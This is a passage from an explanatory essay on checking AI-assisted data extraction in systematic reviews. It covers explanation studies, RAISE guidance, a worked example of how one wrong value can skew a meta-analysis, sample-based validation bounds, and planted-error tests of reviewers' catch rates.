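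Other clinical results suggest that explanations have a small effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

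A positive result for explanations can be misleading if the AI is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that used only correct AI advice, so an explanation that made clinicians accept all advice would have looked beneficial.

### Which steps apply to trial reports

A doctor often cannot confirm a diagnosis on the spot, and may have only the heat map, the X-ray and their own judgement until a further test or the course of the illness settles the question. A reviewer who doubts an extracted value, however, can check it against the trial report.

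Cinà and colleagues draw a related distinction between medical images and health records. Single pixels have no meaning of their own, so a clinician cannot tell why the model relied on them. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. A table cell with its row label and column heading is even easier to judge, because it can establish the value by itself.

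The criticism therefore applies with different force to the different things a reviewer may see.

| Shown to the reviewer | What the reviewer can check | Force of the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Whether the report, read in context, gives this value | Weak |
| Written calculation | The numbers, the formula and its assumptions | Weak |
| Feature attribution | Nothing about the scores themselves | Strong |
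| Stated confidence | Nothing about one score | Strong |
| Reason for a judged item | The facts, but not the choice of criterion | Moderate |
| "Not reported" | The whole report, by searching it | Strong unless the reviewer searches |

The objection to approximations applies in full to attribution scores, which approximate the model's behaviour, but not to source passages, which are part of the trial report.

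Items that require judgment are most like diagnosis, because the trial report does not determine which criterion to apply. A reviewer may accept the model's criterion without noticing that others were possible.

People also tend to fill gaps with a plausible story when they check source passages. A reviewer who sees -3.8 highlighted in the right row may assume that the column is also right. Hatherley and colleagues recommend making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, or making them wait 30 seconds to see it. In a systematic review, committing first means extracting the data independently, which teams could reserve for the values that matter most.

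Validation has a weakness similar to the one Ghassemi and colleagues find in explanations, because it cannot show whether a particular output is correct. A model that is right on 99% of values in a good test may still be wrong on the value a reviewer is checking. There may be nothing better than validation in diagnosis, but in data extraction the reviewer can determine whether an entry is correct by comparing it with its source, provided that they read the source properly and the definition is clear.

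### From one wrong value to a guideline

Suppose that lower scores are better in the invented trial and that the comparison arm's mean change at 12 weeks was -1.2. The drug's effect is then -4.2 − (-1.2) = -3.0 points. Nine other trials, each with the same precision, found an effect of -1.0. The correct pooled estimate, using the usual inverse-variance weights, is

0.1 × (-3.0) + 0.9 × (-1.0) = -1.2

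with a 95% confidence interval from -1.7 to -0.7. Now suppose that the model enters the standard error as the standard deviation in both arms and the reviewer accepts it. The trial's weight rises from 10% to about 93%, and the pooled estimate becomes

0.93 × (-3.0) + 0.07 × (-1.0) = -2.9

with an interval from -3.0 to -2.7.

If a guideline panel regards two points as the smallest worthwhile benefit, the correct interval lies entirely below that threshold and the wrong one entirely above it. The panel could recommend a drug it should have rejected, and the narrow interval would make the evidence look unusually strong. A random-effects model would reduce the error's effect, and someone might notice that one trial dominates the forest plot, the chart of the trials' results. But a panel usually works from the pooled estimate and a summary of the evidence. The highlighted cell with its "SE" heading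 remains in the extraction software, so the reviewer who checks the entry may be the last person to see it.

### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance for review teams is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), three papers that cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing tools. Version 4 came out in early March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026).

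RAISE calls mainly for validation and human checking. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains that it currently advises teams to "proceed with mitigations" when they use any tool based on a language model. They must either have people verify the outputs or validate the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, are stricter about data extraction, which they list among the uses that require validation within the review. Their examples of uses that require human verification are drafting text and translating search queries. On their account, checking every entry would not by itself show that the tool performs well for that review. They mention explainability only as a consideration for people who build and evaluate language-model tools.

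Flemyng and colleagues (2025) set out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence on using AI in reviews. Review authors remain responsible for their review, must use AI with human oversight, and must justify its use with evidence that the tool is sound and suits their review. If they are unsure, they may need to pilot it. They should also describe any steps they took to verify its outputs. The statement does not require an explanation for each extracted value.

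NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, published a position on AI in 2024. Zhao's *Beyond Automation* summarises it as a call to use AI to augment human involvement, not replace it, with an emphasis on transparency. A team can keep people involved and be transparent about how it used a model without explaining how the model produced each number.

Flemyng notes that the field has no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be, but gives the limits that the CESAR platform trial will use. For data extraction, the trial will drop a tool if major errors exceed 3% of items or sensitivity falls below 92%. It will also drop a tool if even the optimistic end of the confidence interval misses the targets of 2% for major errors and 97% for sensitivity. In the six reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, AI-assisted extraction and people working alone both had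 a sensitivity below 90%, so neither would have met the 92% limit if CESAR measures sensitivity the same way.

### Validation by sampling

A team can validate a tool within its review by drawing a random sample of finished entries and comparing them with the trial reports. Suppose it checks 300 values and finds no errors. The true error rate, p, is probably not zero, but it cannot be very high. The chance of drawing 300 correct values is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

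(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size.

This calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error in the sample. Suppose they catch only 55%, which is about how often the students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment rejected wrong answers when they saw highlights. Each value then reveals an error with probability 0.55 × p, so

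(1 − 0.55p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 0.0099 / 0.55 = 0.018

The bound rises to about 1.8%. To bring it back to 1%, the team would have to check about 545 values without finding an error. The same adjustment applies if the checkers find errors.

| Errors found in 300 values | Upper bound if checkers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
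| 3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Even a low error rate can leave many errors. In a review of 50 trials with 133 columns each, an error rate of 1.8% means about 120 errors in 6,650 entries. Rudin makes a similar calculation for COMPAS, where a typing error rate of 1% would put at least one error in more than half of the forms with 130 inputs. At that 1% rate, and with independent errors, 74% of forms with 133 columns would contain at least one.

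The sample needs enough values from each important column, as do tests of a confidence cut-off. If only 15 of the 300 values are standard deviations and all 15 are right, the error rate for standard deviations could still be as high as 18%. Errors tend to cluster in confusing trial reports, so a sample of six values from each of 50 trials is more informative than 300 values from three trials.

A random audit is also unlikely to catch one particular mistake. The standard-error mistake in the example above affected two cells out of 6,650, and a sample of 300 would have only about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. Teams should therefore use sampling to estimate the general error rate, and check every value that enters an important meta-analysis.

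### Planted errors

A team can estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by planting errors in the data extraction form. Someone who will not do the checking replaces a number of correct entries with wrong ones and keeps a list. The checkers then work through the form as usual. If they find 22 of 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 55%.

With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 40% to 69%. A cautious team would use the lower figure, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.8% to 2.5% when no errors are found in a sample of 300. Planting 100 errors and catching 55 would narrow the interval to between 45% and 64%.

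The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors remain after a full check. If the checkers find 55% of the planted errors and 11 real ones, the form probably contained about 11 / 0.55 = 20 real errors, so about nine remain.

Both calculations depend on planted errors being about as hard to find as real ones. An absurd number is easy to spot and would make the checkers look better than they are. Better examples are a 24-week result in a 12-week column, a value from the wrong arm, a standard error in place of a standard deviation, and a blank where the report gives a number. The mix should match the mistakes the model makes. With enough planted errors, a team can work out the catch rate for each kind. Checkers may be more careful if they know about the test, so the measured rate may be higher than their usual one.

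The software should attach the same kind of explanation to a planted error as to any other entry. If the planted error is a 24-week result entered in place of the 12-week one, the software should highlight the 24-week cell, because a highlight on the 12-week cell would give the error away. Researchers can also plant faults in the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians were not told that the reasons for a model's suggested insulin dose had been deliberately scrambled in ten cases. Researchers could run a similar test in data extraction by attaching a passage from the wrong table to a correct value and counting how many reviewers notice that the passage does not support it.

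Before the analysis, the team has to restore every original value from the list, including those that the checkers "corrected" to something else. A planted false standard error left in the data would distort the pooled estimate just as a genuine extraction mistake would.
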